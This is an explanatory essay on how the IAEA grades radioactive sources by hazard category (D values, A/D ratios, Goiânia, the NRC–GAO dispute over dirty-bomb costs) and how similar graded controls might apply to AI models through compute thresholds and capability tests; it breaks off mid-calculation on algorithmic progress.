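# Grading AI controls by hazard category, on the model of radioactive source regulation

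## Radioactive sources, AI models and the idea of graded control

A radioactive source is a quantity of radioactive material, usually sealed in a metal capsule, used in medicine, industry or research. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and factories and oil companies use them for measurement and inspection. Regulators in many countries sort sources into five categories, from Category 1 (most dangerous) to Category 5 (least dangerous), and require tighter security and closer licensing for the more dangerous ones. This is called a graded approach, meaning that the strictness of control should match the size of the hazard. Legislators and AI companies have begun to grade the duties on AI models similarly, and they can use the regulation of sources, which has been graded this way for more than twenty years, as a worked example.

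### What sources do, and how they do harm

The strength of a radioactive source is its activity, the number of its atoms that decay each second, measured in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays a second. The most commonly used substances are cobalt-60, cesium-137, iridium-192 and americium-241, according to *Radioactive Source Uses, Risks, and Control*, a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Hospitals aim radiation at tumors from outside the body (teletherapy) or place a small source inside it (brachytherapy). Industrial plants sterilize medical equipment and food in large irradiators. Radiographers look for hidden defects in metal parts, and oil crews lower sources into wells to study the rock. Until the 1950s, users could generally get only natural radioactive substances such as radium, according to *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*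 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues international standards on radiation safety.

While the capsule is intact, the danger is radiation passing through it into people nearby. Several accidents began when someone picked up a small, shiny source and put it in a pocket. According to the IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000), a cesium-137 source of only 0.037 TBq held against the skin delivers enough radiation in about 35 seconds to redden it. A few minutes beside an unshielded Category 1 source can be fatal.

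If the capsule breaks or melts, the contents can spread. People then breathe them in, swallow them or carry them home, and buildings stay contaminated until someone cleans them. Metalworks have accidentally melted sources along with scrap. After one such accident in Mexico in 1983, cleanup and related losses came to about 34 million US dollars, a figure the IAEA repeats in *Security of radioactive sources* (2003).

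A "dirty bomb", or radiological dispersal device, is designed to scatter radioactive material, typically with ordinary explosives. It is not a nuclear weapon. An article in the IAEA Bulletin judged that radiation from a typical device would kill few people, if any, soon after exposure, though many could panic and the material could spread over wide areas. The National Academies expect that the blast would cause most of the immediate deaths and that the greater loss would be land and buildings that nobody could use. Cesium-137 often comes as a powdery salt, cesium chloride, which disperses more easily than solid pellets of cobalt-60, and many governments are trying to reduce or end its use.

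### Goiânia, 1987

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, a state capital in central Brazil, moved to new premises. It took its cobalt-60 machine but left a cesium-137 machine behind, and did not tell the licensing authority, although its license required it to. Part of the old building was later demolished, leaving the machine unsecured.

On 13 September 1987 two people removed the assembly that held the source, hoping to sell it for scrap. They took it home, tried to dismantle it and damaged the capsule, which contained 50.9 TBq of cesium chloride. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Over several days friends and relatives came to see it, families took away fragments the size of rice grains, and some people daubed the powder on their skin. People soon fell ill. A physician did not recognize the signs of radiation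 sickness until 28 September, and the next day a physicist measured high radiation levels and alerted the authorities. One of the victims had worked out that the illnesses were connected with the capsule and had taken what was left of it to the public health department.

Twenty people needed hospital treatment after the Goiania accident, and four of them died within four weeks of admission. Monitoring teams checked about 112,000 people and found contamination in or on 249 of them, according to the IAEA's report, *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). They also found significant contamination in 85 houses; 200 residents had to leave 41 of these, and workers demolished seven. The cleanup produced 3,500 cubic meters of waste, which filled more than 275 trucks. The IAEA's reviewers blamed that volume on the very strict cleanup limits that officials chose under political and public pressure.

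Nobody in Goiânia meant any harm, and the machine was ordinary hospital equipment under an ordinary license, but its owner stopped looking after it. It became what regulators call an orphan source, one outside regulatory control because it was lost, abandoned, stolen or never known to regulators. When the IAEA reviewed accident records in 2000, it found that accidents typically began when a holder lost control of a source and it ended up in public places where nobody knew what it was. Such accidents continued after the reforms that followed. In 2010 Delhi University broke national rules by auctioning off an irradiator it had not used since 1985. Scrap workers took it apart, seven people received radiation doses, and one died.

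### How the categories came about

The IAEA's 1988 bulletin article *Radiation sources* described new programs, prompted by the accidents of the 1980s, to help governments control sources and dispose of old ones. A common scale for ranking sources by danger took another decade to develop. In September 1998 the IAEA, Interpol, the European Commission and the World Customs Organization held an international conference in Dijon, France, on the safety and security of sources. Greta Dicus, a commissioner at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned there that control outside the power industry was too loose. The trade journal NEI Magazine quoted her as saying that about 200 lost, stolen or abandoned sources and devices were reported to her agency each year.

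The IAEA's member states then asked for proposals, and in September 1999 its Board of Governors approved an action plan that included a system for ranking sources. The agency gave the ranking high priority because other parts of the plan depended on it. Without an agreed order of danger, officials have no common basis for deciding which missing sources to look for first or how closely to examine a license application.

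The first ranking, published in December 2000, sorted whole types of use into three categories. Teletherapy machines, irradiators and industrial radiography went into Category 1. Radiography sources are much weaker than the others in that group, but they are small and portable and had caused more accidents than any other type. The scheme covered a limited range of uses and gave regulators no numerical scale for ranking the rest.

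After a further conference in Buenos Aires that same month, the IAEA reviewed the scheme, and in July 2003 it published a replacement, *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003). This version sorts sources into five categories, starting from the activity of a source divided by the D value of its substance. The D value is the activity above which a source out of control could kill or permanently injure someone. Industrial radiography is now in Category 2. In 2005 the agency turned the system into a safety guide, RS-G-1.9, which regulators still cite by that number.

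The attacks of September 11, 2001 came during this work, one day after the IAEA's board approved a revised action plan. Until then, regulators had mostly protected sources against unqualified people who might come across them and thieves who wanted money. The IAEA's 2003 security guidance also covered people who would seek out a source to irradiate others or scatter its contents. One such case was already known. In 1995 Chechens had placed a container of cesium-137 in a Moscow park, though nobody dispersed it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, said source security had "taken on a new urgency since 9/11".

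At a meeting in August 2002, experts from IAEA member states strengthened the security provisions of the *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004), an existing set of recommendations to governments. The IAEA's board approved the final text in September 2003. The agency describes the code as not legally binding, and states that support it notify the director general in writing.

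The scale did not quite fit the new concern with terrorism. The categories rank sources by the severe injuries they could cause within a short time, while a dirty bomb would probably do more damage through contamination, cost and fear. The IAEA had left out economic and social damage because nobody had developed a method for measuring and comparing it across countries. Member states acknowledged this gap in the preamble to the IAEA's code but adopted the categories anyway, apparently because they preferred an incomplete scale that every government shared to waiting for a fuller one.

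### AI models in brief

The AI models discussed here are large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are therefore roughly analogous to the radioactive material in a source's capsule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it gives a rough early indication of what a model may be able to do.

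With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot monitor the people who run the model or cut them off. Users can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and it can give a model new skills or weaken the safeguards that the developer trained into it.

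### Nuclear precedents for AI

Writers on AI policy have drawn on the nuclear field for years, mostly on weapons and power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, kept works that engaged with an actual nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

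- **Early development and governance.** These works study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failure of the first plans for international control after the war. Several ask whether secrecy among scientists helped. Hatz reports mixed and mostly discouraging answers.
- **International security and strategy.** Here scholars adapt ideas such as deterrence. One proposal holds that rival states could deter each other from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.
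- **International institutions and agreements.** The recurring proposal is an "IAEA for AI". Most analyses that take it up also stress how hard inspectors would find it to monitor software, and some therefore prefer to control advanced chips, much as states control the material for bombs.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This is the newest group. Its authors look at how governments regulate nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and draw lessons about proof of safety before operation, liability, outside audits and the reporting of incidents. Hatz finds it quite optimistic.

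A comparison with radioactive sources belongs mainly in the fourth group, and partly in the third because sources cross borders. The literature has little, and possibly nothing, on this comparison. Hatz discusses no work on sources, but this is weak evidence because the search terms she lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", and none for sources. More recent writing uses the same precedents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which considers how states might verify an agreement on AI chips, draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections. It cautions that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but cannot detect chips that way.

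Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against the common complaint that nuclear technology and AI differ too much. She argues that writers use it to supply concepts, give warnings and widen the range of policies people will discuss, and that none of these uses requires a close similarity. But she accepts that directly transferring a policy does. Adopting a system of hazard categories with duties attached would be such a transfer, so it matters a good deal which part of the nuclear field the system comes from. Radioactive sources look closer to AI models than nuclear weapons do in four respects.

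Radioactive sources are useful, and their regulators intend people to go on using them. In its security guidance, the IAEA recommends a balance that lets authorized users work "without undue hindrance". Weapons rules do not have to accommodate hospitals or factories, as rules for radioactive sources do. People in nearly every trade use AI, and they would lose a great deal if every model were treated as contraband.

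Hatz lists the dominance of private industry among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments built and owned. The difference is smaller for radioactive sources, which private bodies also hold. A private clinic held the source involved in the Goiânia accident, and regulators of sources deal mainly with hospitals, universities and firms, many of which know much less about radiation than the regulator does. In AI, the companies usually know more than the regulator, so the two fields are alike in ownership more than in expertise.

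Sources are also numerous. ElBaradei spoke of millions around the world, most of them very weak. No regulator has the staff to examine all of them with equal care, and the IAEA says one purpose of the categories is to help governments set priorities within their resources. AI regulators face the same problem with models and the many variants that people make by fine-tuning them.

Radioactive sources differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The IAEA's 2000 report lists radium implants for cancer treatment with activities as low as 0.00003 TBq, and irradiators for food and medical supplies that reach 400,000 TBq, more than ten billion times as much. For the four common substances, the National Academies estimate that Category 1 and 2 sources account for about 90 percent of the activity in use. A government can therefore put most of its effort into a small share of sources and still cover most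 of the hazard. AI models seem to differ in danger too. A program that sorts photographs plainly calls for different treatment from a model that can help plan a cyberattack. But AI has no accepted unit like the becquerel for measuring the difference, and a model, unlike a capsule of cobalt, is a file that people can copy.

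## How a radioactive source gets its category

The IAEA's safety guide RS-G-1.9 gives a radioactive source a first category based on its A/D ratio, which is the activity of the source (A) divided by the D value of its substance (D). Dividing by D puts all substances on one scale, because the same activity can be much more dangerous in one substance than in another. One terabecquerel of cobalt-60 can kill a person who stays near it for hours or days, while one terabecquerel of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, gives off radiation too weak to pass through the skin. Officials can then move the source up or down from its first category according to how people use it.

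### The D value

The D value is based on the harm that the IAEA calls a severe deterministic effect. Deterministic effects, such as burns and radiation sickness, generally appear only above a threshold dose and worsen as the dose rises. They are severe if they kill, threaten life or leave a permanent injury that reduces quality of life. Skin reddening that heals is not severe, and cancer is not a deterministic effect because radiation only raises a person's chance of developing it years later.

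To find a substance's D value, specialists calculate how much of it would cause severe harm in several scenarios. In some, the source is intact but unshielded, and someone carries it in the hand for one hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or people spend days or weeks in a room with it. The activity that would be dangerous in these scenarios is called D1. In the others, a fire, an explosion or a person scatters the material, and people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin. These scenarios give a separate figure, D2. The IAEA did not consider deliberately contaminated food.

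The calculation also needs a dose at which harm counts as severe. The doses below are in grays (Gy), which measure the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue.

| Exposure | Dose taken as dangerous |
|---|---|
| Bone marrow | 1 Gy in 2 days |
| Lung, from gamma or beta radiation | 6 Gy in 2 days |
| Lung, from inhaled material that emits alpha particles | 25 Gy in 1 year |
| Thyroid | 5 Gy in 2 days |
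| Tissue touching a source | 25 Gy in 10 hours at a depth of 2 cm (1 cm in the hand) |
| Bone marrow, from a source too big to carry | 1 Gy in 100 hours at a distance of 1 meter |

The two-day limits for marrow and lung come from international safety standards, which treat them as levels where intervening to prevent early deaths is always justified. The one-year limit for the lung comes from experiments on beagles, which died of lung damage within eighteen months, according to the IAEA's 2003 version of the system. The contact limit draws on an accident at Lilo, in Georgia. Doctors can treat dead tissue in a thigh without lasting loss if the dose about 2 cm from the source stays below 25 Gy. For a hand, the same limit has to apply at 1 cm.

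One terabecquerel of cobalt-60, for example, delivers roughly 0.3 Gy an hour at a distance of one meter, or about 30 Gy in 100 hours. The limit for a source too big to carry is 1 Gy, so about one thirtieth of a terabecquerel would reach it, which is close to the published D value of 0.03 TBq. This match does not prove that the 100-hour limit set the value, because the IAEA's table does not show which limit was decisive for each substance. For that reason, the agency warns readers not to work backward from a D value to the dose a person would receive.

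The IAEA uses the lower of D1 and D2 as the D value, so the value reflects the more dangerous route. The D value is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, 0.06 for americium-241, 0.08 for iridium-192, 0.1 for cesium-137 and 2,000 for tritium. A terabecquerel of cobalt-60 therefore adds about 67,000 times as much to the ratio as a terabecquerel of tritium.

When the IAEA designed the categories, its emergency planners had already worked out the D values to decide which sources needed an urgent response. The agency had first considered using the activity limits in its transport regulations, but rejected them because they served a narrower purpose and included artificial cut-offs for some substances. The IAEA's *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006) gives values for more than 400 substances. In European law, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) adopts the IAEA's D value for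 any substance missing from its own table.

### Four boundaries, five categories

Four values of the ratio separate the five categories. The table lists these values, the equivalent activities of cobalt-60, and typical uses. The descriptions of harm follow *Categories of radiation sources*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and refer to unshielded material.

| Category | A/D ratio | Cobalt-60 (TBq) | Possible harm | Typical uses |
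|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 or more | 30 or more | Probably fatal to be close for a few minutes to an hour | Irradiators, teletherapy |
| 2 | 10 to 1000 | 0.3 to 30 | Possibly fatal to be close for hours to days | Industrial radiography, high-dose-rate brachytherapy |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.03 to 0.3 | Permanent injury possible after hours of handling; death unlikely | Fixed industrial gauges, well logging |
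| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.0003 to 0.03 | Permanent injury very unlikely | Portable gauges, low-dose-rate brachytherapy |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.0003 | No permanent injury | X-ray fluorescence devices |

The boundaries at 1 and 10 are based on dose. A source with a ratio of 1 has, by definition, just enough activity to cause severe deterministic harm. According to the IAEA, exposure to a source with ten times that activity could threaten life in a relatively short time.

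The boundaries at 1000 and 0.01 rest on the professional judgment of IAEA specialists, who also drew on operating experience and the lessons of accidents. They chose 1000 to separate some very strong sources, such as radioisotope thermoelectric generators, from the much weaker ones used in high-dose-rate brachytherapy. These generators make electricity from the heat of decaying strontium or plutonium. The specialists chose 0.01 to divide the many kinds of source that fall below the D value. Category 5 also has a lower limit, because very small quantities are exempt from regulation.

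The choice of five categories was a compromise. With too few, countries might split them to suit their own needs, and the same source could then be ranked differently in different countries. Too many would be hard to apply and would suggest more precision than the method has. The IAEA tells regulators not to subdivide the five for the same reasons. The guide gives D values to only one significant figure, which also supports this advice.

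The IAEA stated in 2003 that combining categories is acceptable. The NRC in effect does this, because its rules define only Categories 1 and 2. The breadth of the categories is a drawback, however. Category 1 has no upper limit, so the largest irradiators in the IAEA's 2003 data, with a ratio of about 19 million, share it with sources nearly 20,000 times weaker.

### How decay changes the ratio

A source loses activity as its atoms decay, so its ratio falls with time. A typical cobalt-60 teletherapy source holds about 150 TBq when in use. Dividing by 0.03 gives a ratio of 5,000, well inside Category 1. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.27 years, and the ratio has to fall by a factor of five to reach 1000:

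t = 5.27 × log₂(5,000 / 1,000) = 5.27 × 2.32 ≈ 12.2 years

After a little over twelve years the source has decayed to 30 TBq and, by the ratio alone, drops into Category 2. It stays there for another 35 years. Its ratio falls below 1 after about 65 years, and it reaches Category 5 after about a century. Hospitals usually want a new source long before that, so an old one can still be very dangerous when its owner discards it. In December 2013 thieves in Mexico unknowingly took a disused teletherapy source when they stole the truck carrying it to a waste store. According to the National Academies, the source still held about 70 TBq, a ratio above 2,000.

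How quickly a source decays depends on the substance. Iridium-192, which is usually used for radiography, has a half-life of 74 days. A typical source starts at 3.7 TBq, with a ratio of 46, and would drop out of Category 2 after about five and a half months. Users replace it every three or four months, when its ratio is still about 15 or more. Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so a source can still be in its original category after the company or clinic that bought it has closed.

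### Sources kept together

Someone who can reach one source in a storeroom can usually reach the others. Where sources are close together, for example in the same room, building or storage enclosure, the IAEA lets regulators treat them as one. This is aggregation. The regulator adds up the activity of each substance, divides each sum by that substance's D value and adds the results:

Aggregate A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₙ) / Dₙ

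Here Aᵢ,ₙ is the activity of source i of substance n, and Dₙ is the D value of that substance. Cesium-137 has a D value of 0.1 TBq, so a 0.6 TBq source has a ratio of 6 and belongs in Category 3. Two such sources kept together have a ratio of 12, which puts them in Category 2. The formula also works for mixtures. A 0.5 TBq cesium-137 source (ratio 5) and a 0.36 TBq americium-241 source (ratio 6) have a combined ratio of 11, which is also Category 2. Adding their activities without dividing by the D values would give 0.86 TBq, which has no meaning on the scale.

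Some machines get their category from the combined activity of their sources. The gamma knife, which treats brain lesions, focuses radiation from more than 200 small cobalt-60 sources on one point. A typical machine holds about 260 TBq, so each source has roughly 1.3 TBq and would be Category 2 by itself. The whole machine has a ratio of about 8,600, which puts it in Category 1.

The number of sources needed to reach the next category depends on where they fall within their current one. It takes ten sources at the bottom of Category 3 to reach Category 2, and a hundred at the bottom of Category 2 to reach Category 1, but only two near the top of either category. Aggregation therefore stops a holder from avoiding stricter rules by splitting a large amount into small capsules, as long as the regulator knows where all the capsules are. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office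 (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, showed the weakness of this condition when they used forged licenses to buy Category 3 amounts from two vendors, as described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

The IAEA lets the regulator decide whether to aggregate sources. It notes that a factory making gauges and a plant using them may need different treatment even if their total activity is the same.

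### Where judgment overrides the ratio

The ratio describes the harm a source could do if control of it were lost, but not how likely that loss is, which depends on whether the source moves around, who watches it and how often similar sources have caused accidents. After calculating the ratios, IAEA specialists reviewed each type of use with these factors in mind and tried to keep each use in a single category. The table gives some of the results, with ratios from the IAEA's 2003 data.

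| Source | Ratio | Category by ratio | Category assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 power unit, typical | 740 | 2 | 1 |
| Cesium-137 teletherapy, typical | 190 | 2 | 1 |
| Iridium-192 brachytherapy at high or medium dose rate, typical | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Ytterbium-169 radiography, typical | 0.62 | 4 | 2 |
| Cobalt-60 level gauge, largest | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Americium-beryllium well logging, typical | 12 | 2 | 3 |

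Power units moved up because they often stand unattended in remote places and may hold large amounts of strontium or plutonium. The boundary at 1000 was supposed to set these units apart, but the typical strontium unit falls below it and reaches the higher category only through the override. The boundary remains, although land-based units of this kind have since gone out of use in the United States, according to the National Academies.

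Teletherapy machines were placed in Category 1 as a group, so a cobalt machine whose ratio has decayed below 1000 stays there as long as the regulator ranks it by use. The Goiânia teletherapy source held 50.9 TBq of cesium-137, a ratio of 509, which alone would have put it in Category 2.

Ytterbium radiography sources moved up two categories. The IAEA justified this by the relatively large number of accidental exposures in industrial radiography, without singling out ytterbium. But the activity of a typical ytterbium source is below ytterbium's D value, so the source should not be able to cause a severe injury. Putting it in Category 2 makes sense mainly because it gives radiographers one rule, whatever substance is in the device.

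Level gauges, by contrast, moved down. Their usual ratios lie in Category 3, and few people can get near the stronger gauges. The reason for moving the typical well-logging source down is less clear, because crews drive these sources between oil fields and the IAEA treated mobility as a reason for caution elsewhere.

A few uses have no fixed category. Cesium calibration sources have ratios from 0.56 to about 1,100, which span Category 4 to Category 1, so regulators have to judge each one. Plutonium-powered pacemakers, with a typical ratio of 1.9, are also unassigned. If a source's use is unknown or not on the IAEA's list, the regulator can categorize it by the ratio alone. This often happens at a border, where an importer's papers may not show what the source is for. A national regulator may change the recommended category if it knows more about a source, such as its chemical form or the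 conditions of its use.

The IAEA calls this stage "necessarily subjective", but readers can check it fairly easily because the guide prints the category based on the ratio next to the recommended one. They can see which sources changed category and question the reasons.

### What the ratio leaves out

When the IAEA set the D values, it considered scattered material only for the radiation doses that people would receive. The categories ignore economic and social damage, including cleanup costs, which differ from country to country. The calculation also leaves out cancer risk. The agency argued that this risk is generally higher in the more dangerous categories, and that immediate injuries would overshadow it in the short term.

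A source's category does not reflect how long its contamination would last, which greatly affects what the owners of contaminated buildings would pay. One terabecquerel of cesium-137 has a ratio of 10 and one terabecquerel of iridium-192 has a ratio of 12.5, so both are Category 2. If each were scattered over a street, more than 95 percent of the cesium would remain after two years, but only about a thousandth of the iridium.

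In 2021 the National Academies recommended that the IAEA, the NRC and other bodies consider changing their categories to account for cancer risk and economic and social harm. Part of the evidence came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, which modeled dirty bombs in lower Manhattan. In its model, a bomb with a Category 1 source reduced economic output by about $30 billion, and one with a Category 3 source by about $24 billion. The loss was only 20 percent smaller even though the Category 3 source had less than a tenth of the activity. Sandia expected 195,000 people to evacuate in the Category 1 case and 102,000 in the Category 3 case. It expected deaths from the evacuations but none from radiation.

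An accident gave the committee a second argument. In May 2019 contractors were removing a cesium-137 irradiator source of about 107 TBq from a University of Washington research building when about 0.037 TBq leaked. That amount has a ratio of 0.37, which is Category 4. Thirteen people were contaminated, all with low doses. More than 200 researchers and staff had to move out, and the committee expected the cost to exceed $100 million. FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations* gives a later figure of $156 million. The accident shows that a tiny release can be very expensive, but it is weaker evidence that the categories failed, because the source had a ratio of about 1,070 and was in Category 1.

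The committee also had doubts about Sandia's figures. Sandia had not published its inputs, so outsiders could not check them, and the committee called for independent review. It thought the totals were probably too low because they left out the value of lives lost and, apparently, of time away from work. GAO's 2019 report on dirty bombs assumed about 1,500 evacuation deaths from a large device. At the $9.6 million per life that the US Department of Transportation uses, those deaths would add about $14 billion. If a smaller evacuation killed fewer people, counting the deaths would also widen the gap in cost between the two bombs, though it would still be far smaller than the difference in activity.

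The similarity of the two totals is more important than their size, and it may partly reflect an assumption. Sandia counted psychological and social effects as well as physical ones. If its model assumes that customers and workers will avoid a district after any dirty bomb, the strength of the source will make little difference to the loss. People may well behave that way, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the result depends on that assumption.

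Even with reliable figures, economic damage would be hard to add to the ratio. A substance has the same D value in every country, but economic loss depends on where the material lands, how strict the cleanup limits are and how the public reacts. The same capsule could cost billions in Manhattan and very little in a desert. A categorization that included money would need either an agreed reference city or a ranking of places as well as sources. It would probably also put many Category 3 sources near the top, leaving regulators with less guidance on where to start.

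The area that would need cleaning could be a more workable measure, since it does not depend on property prices. The IAEA's public descriptions of the categories already give rough areas, possibly a square kilometer or more for a large Category 1 source and probably a small fraction of a square kilometer for Category 3. The IAEA does not use these areas to set the category boundaries. The National Academies argued that methods for estimating wider damage had improved since 2003, and that uncertainty was no reason to ignore that damage. Its committee still expected a revision to take at least five years.

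### The dispute in the United States

GAO has pressed the same point on the NRC since 2019, when it recommended that the commission count economic damage and evacuation deaths in deciding what security to require. Two 2018 Sandia studies and experts GAO consulted had concluded that smaller amounts of some materials could have an impact comparable to that of much larger amounts, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

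NRC staff rejected the recommendation. The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* said that GAO relied on "faulty assumptions" about the risk and consequences of an attack, and ignored federal work to prevent an attack or limit its damage. Risk also depends on whether anyone is trying to get the material, and an NRC and state working group had found no evidence that adversaries wanted to steal Category 3 amounts. The NRC also cited a federal task force, which reported in 2018 that source security had no significant gaps that agencies were not already addressing. The NRC is a member of that task force, so its support is weaker evidence than it seems.

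The disagreement is partly about which harms security should prevent. The NRC says it will require a measure regardless of cost if security depends on it, and will otherwise weigh the cost and any effect on medical care. Which measures are essential therefore depends on which harms count. Strict protection for Category 3 sources looks excessive if only deaths and injuries from radiation count, but more reasonable if the closure of a business district counts too.

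The National Nuclear Security Administration and an office of the Department of Homeland Security already give economic damage a primary place in their assessments, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). Their programs protect some materials that GAO considers vulnerable under the NRC's rules. By 2024 GAO was no longer relying on persuading the NRC alone, and asked Congress to consider ordering it to count economic damage. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Allison Bawden, a GAO director, as saying that the consequences "differ very little" between large sources and Category 3 ones. The NRC told the newspaper that it still regarded prompt deaths and deterministic effects as the main concern.

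The Securing our Radioactive Materials Act, introduced in February 2025, would require the NRC to include economic and social consequences in its decisions. The bill was still in committee a year later. The NRC restated in a 2025 written answer to GAO's priority recommendations that its security policy remained "based on potential health effects, not socioeconomic impacts".

GAO wrote again to the NRC's chairman on June 25, 2026. According to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the commission had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. In the letter, GAO again suggested that Congress direct the NRC to update its security measures for Category 3 material, which GAO described as dangerous enough to cause permanent injury. This argument relies on health effects, the NRC's own criterion, and follows from the D value, since any source with a ratio of 1 or more could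 cause such an injury.

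## What could measure the hazard of an AI model

Regulators sort radioactive sources by their A/D ratio. Sorting AI models the same way would require an equivalent number, which does not exist yet. Legislators, companies and researchers use three substitutes: the amount of computing used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, and estimates of the harm that people could do with it.

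### What makes the D value usable

Five properties make the ratio usable. It is a property of the source itself, so it is the same in a hospital as in a thief's truck. The owner can calculate it before anyone comes near the source, using the activity the manufacturer measured and the half-life. It is based on scenarios that are the same in every country. The ratios of sources kept together can be added, and a ratio of 1 marks a known threshold of injury.

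| Property of the ratio | Training compute | Capability tests | Estimated expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the object | Yes, though later training adds to it | Partly; scores also depend on tools, budget and safeguards | No; it also depends on attackers and defenders |
| Known before use | Yes, roughly even before training | After training, before release | Only as a forecast |
| Rests on fixed scenarios | Uses none | Yes, until models outgrow the test | The modeler chooses them |
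| Adds up across objects | No | No | Across separate dangers, but not across similar models |
| Tied to a known injury threshold | No | Only through a judgment about what a score means | Yes, but through uncertain estimates |

### Training compute as a first filter

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights, and T the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out further training by trial and reward, which adds to the total.

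That example falls just below the best-known legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of business users. Compute therefore works much like the ratio in the IAEA guide, which gives a first category that officials can override. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

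California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Both states impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a measure of the company that has no counterpart in the rules for radioactive sources. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to report models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

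The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. This was the nearest AI equivalent to a separate D value for each substance. An operation on genomes counted a thousand times as much as one on ordinary text, just as a terabecquerel of cobalt-60 counts for far more than one of tritium. The IAEA derived the ratio between those two substances from radiation doses, but the factor of a thousand was not based on any comparable calculation of injury.

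*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the main argument for using compute as an initial filter. Compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler compared it with risk estimates, capability tests, counts of weights or data, and "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. They judged compute the most suitable for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They also called it an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

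Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. She pointed out that small models often outperform larger, older ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released a year later, took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many, and performed better. Hooker recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines several measures.

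Later work has accepted much of her criticism while defending the filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examined four ways to make a model more capable without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. It still supported thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address part of the fine-tuning problem. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute of the original training. This rule covers large modifications but misses fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute, which may do more to make a model dangerous.

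In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published evidence relevant to the last of the four loopholes. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on simulated cyberattacks, letting it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. The model's results kept improving up to that limit, and the institute expected them to improve further with a larger token budget. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but what the model can do also depends on how much its user spends on running it.

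### How a fixed threshold ages

A radioactive source moves down the hazard scale as it decays, while the category boundaries stay fixed. A model file does not decay, but developers learn to get more capability from each training operation, so new models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time.

Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI measured this drift in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year, a figure that researchers still commonly use for training.

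The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the halving time held, the compute that would now buy what 10²⁵ operations bought then is:

10²⁵ / 2^(28/8) = 10²⁵ / 11.3 ≈ 9 × 10²³

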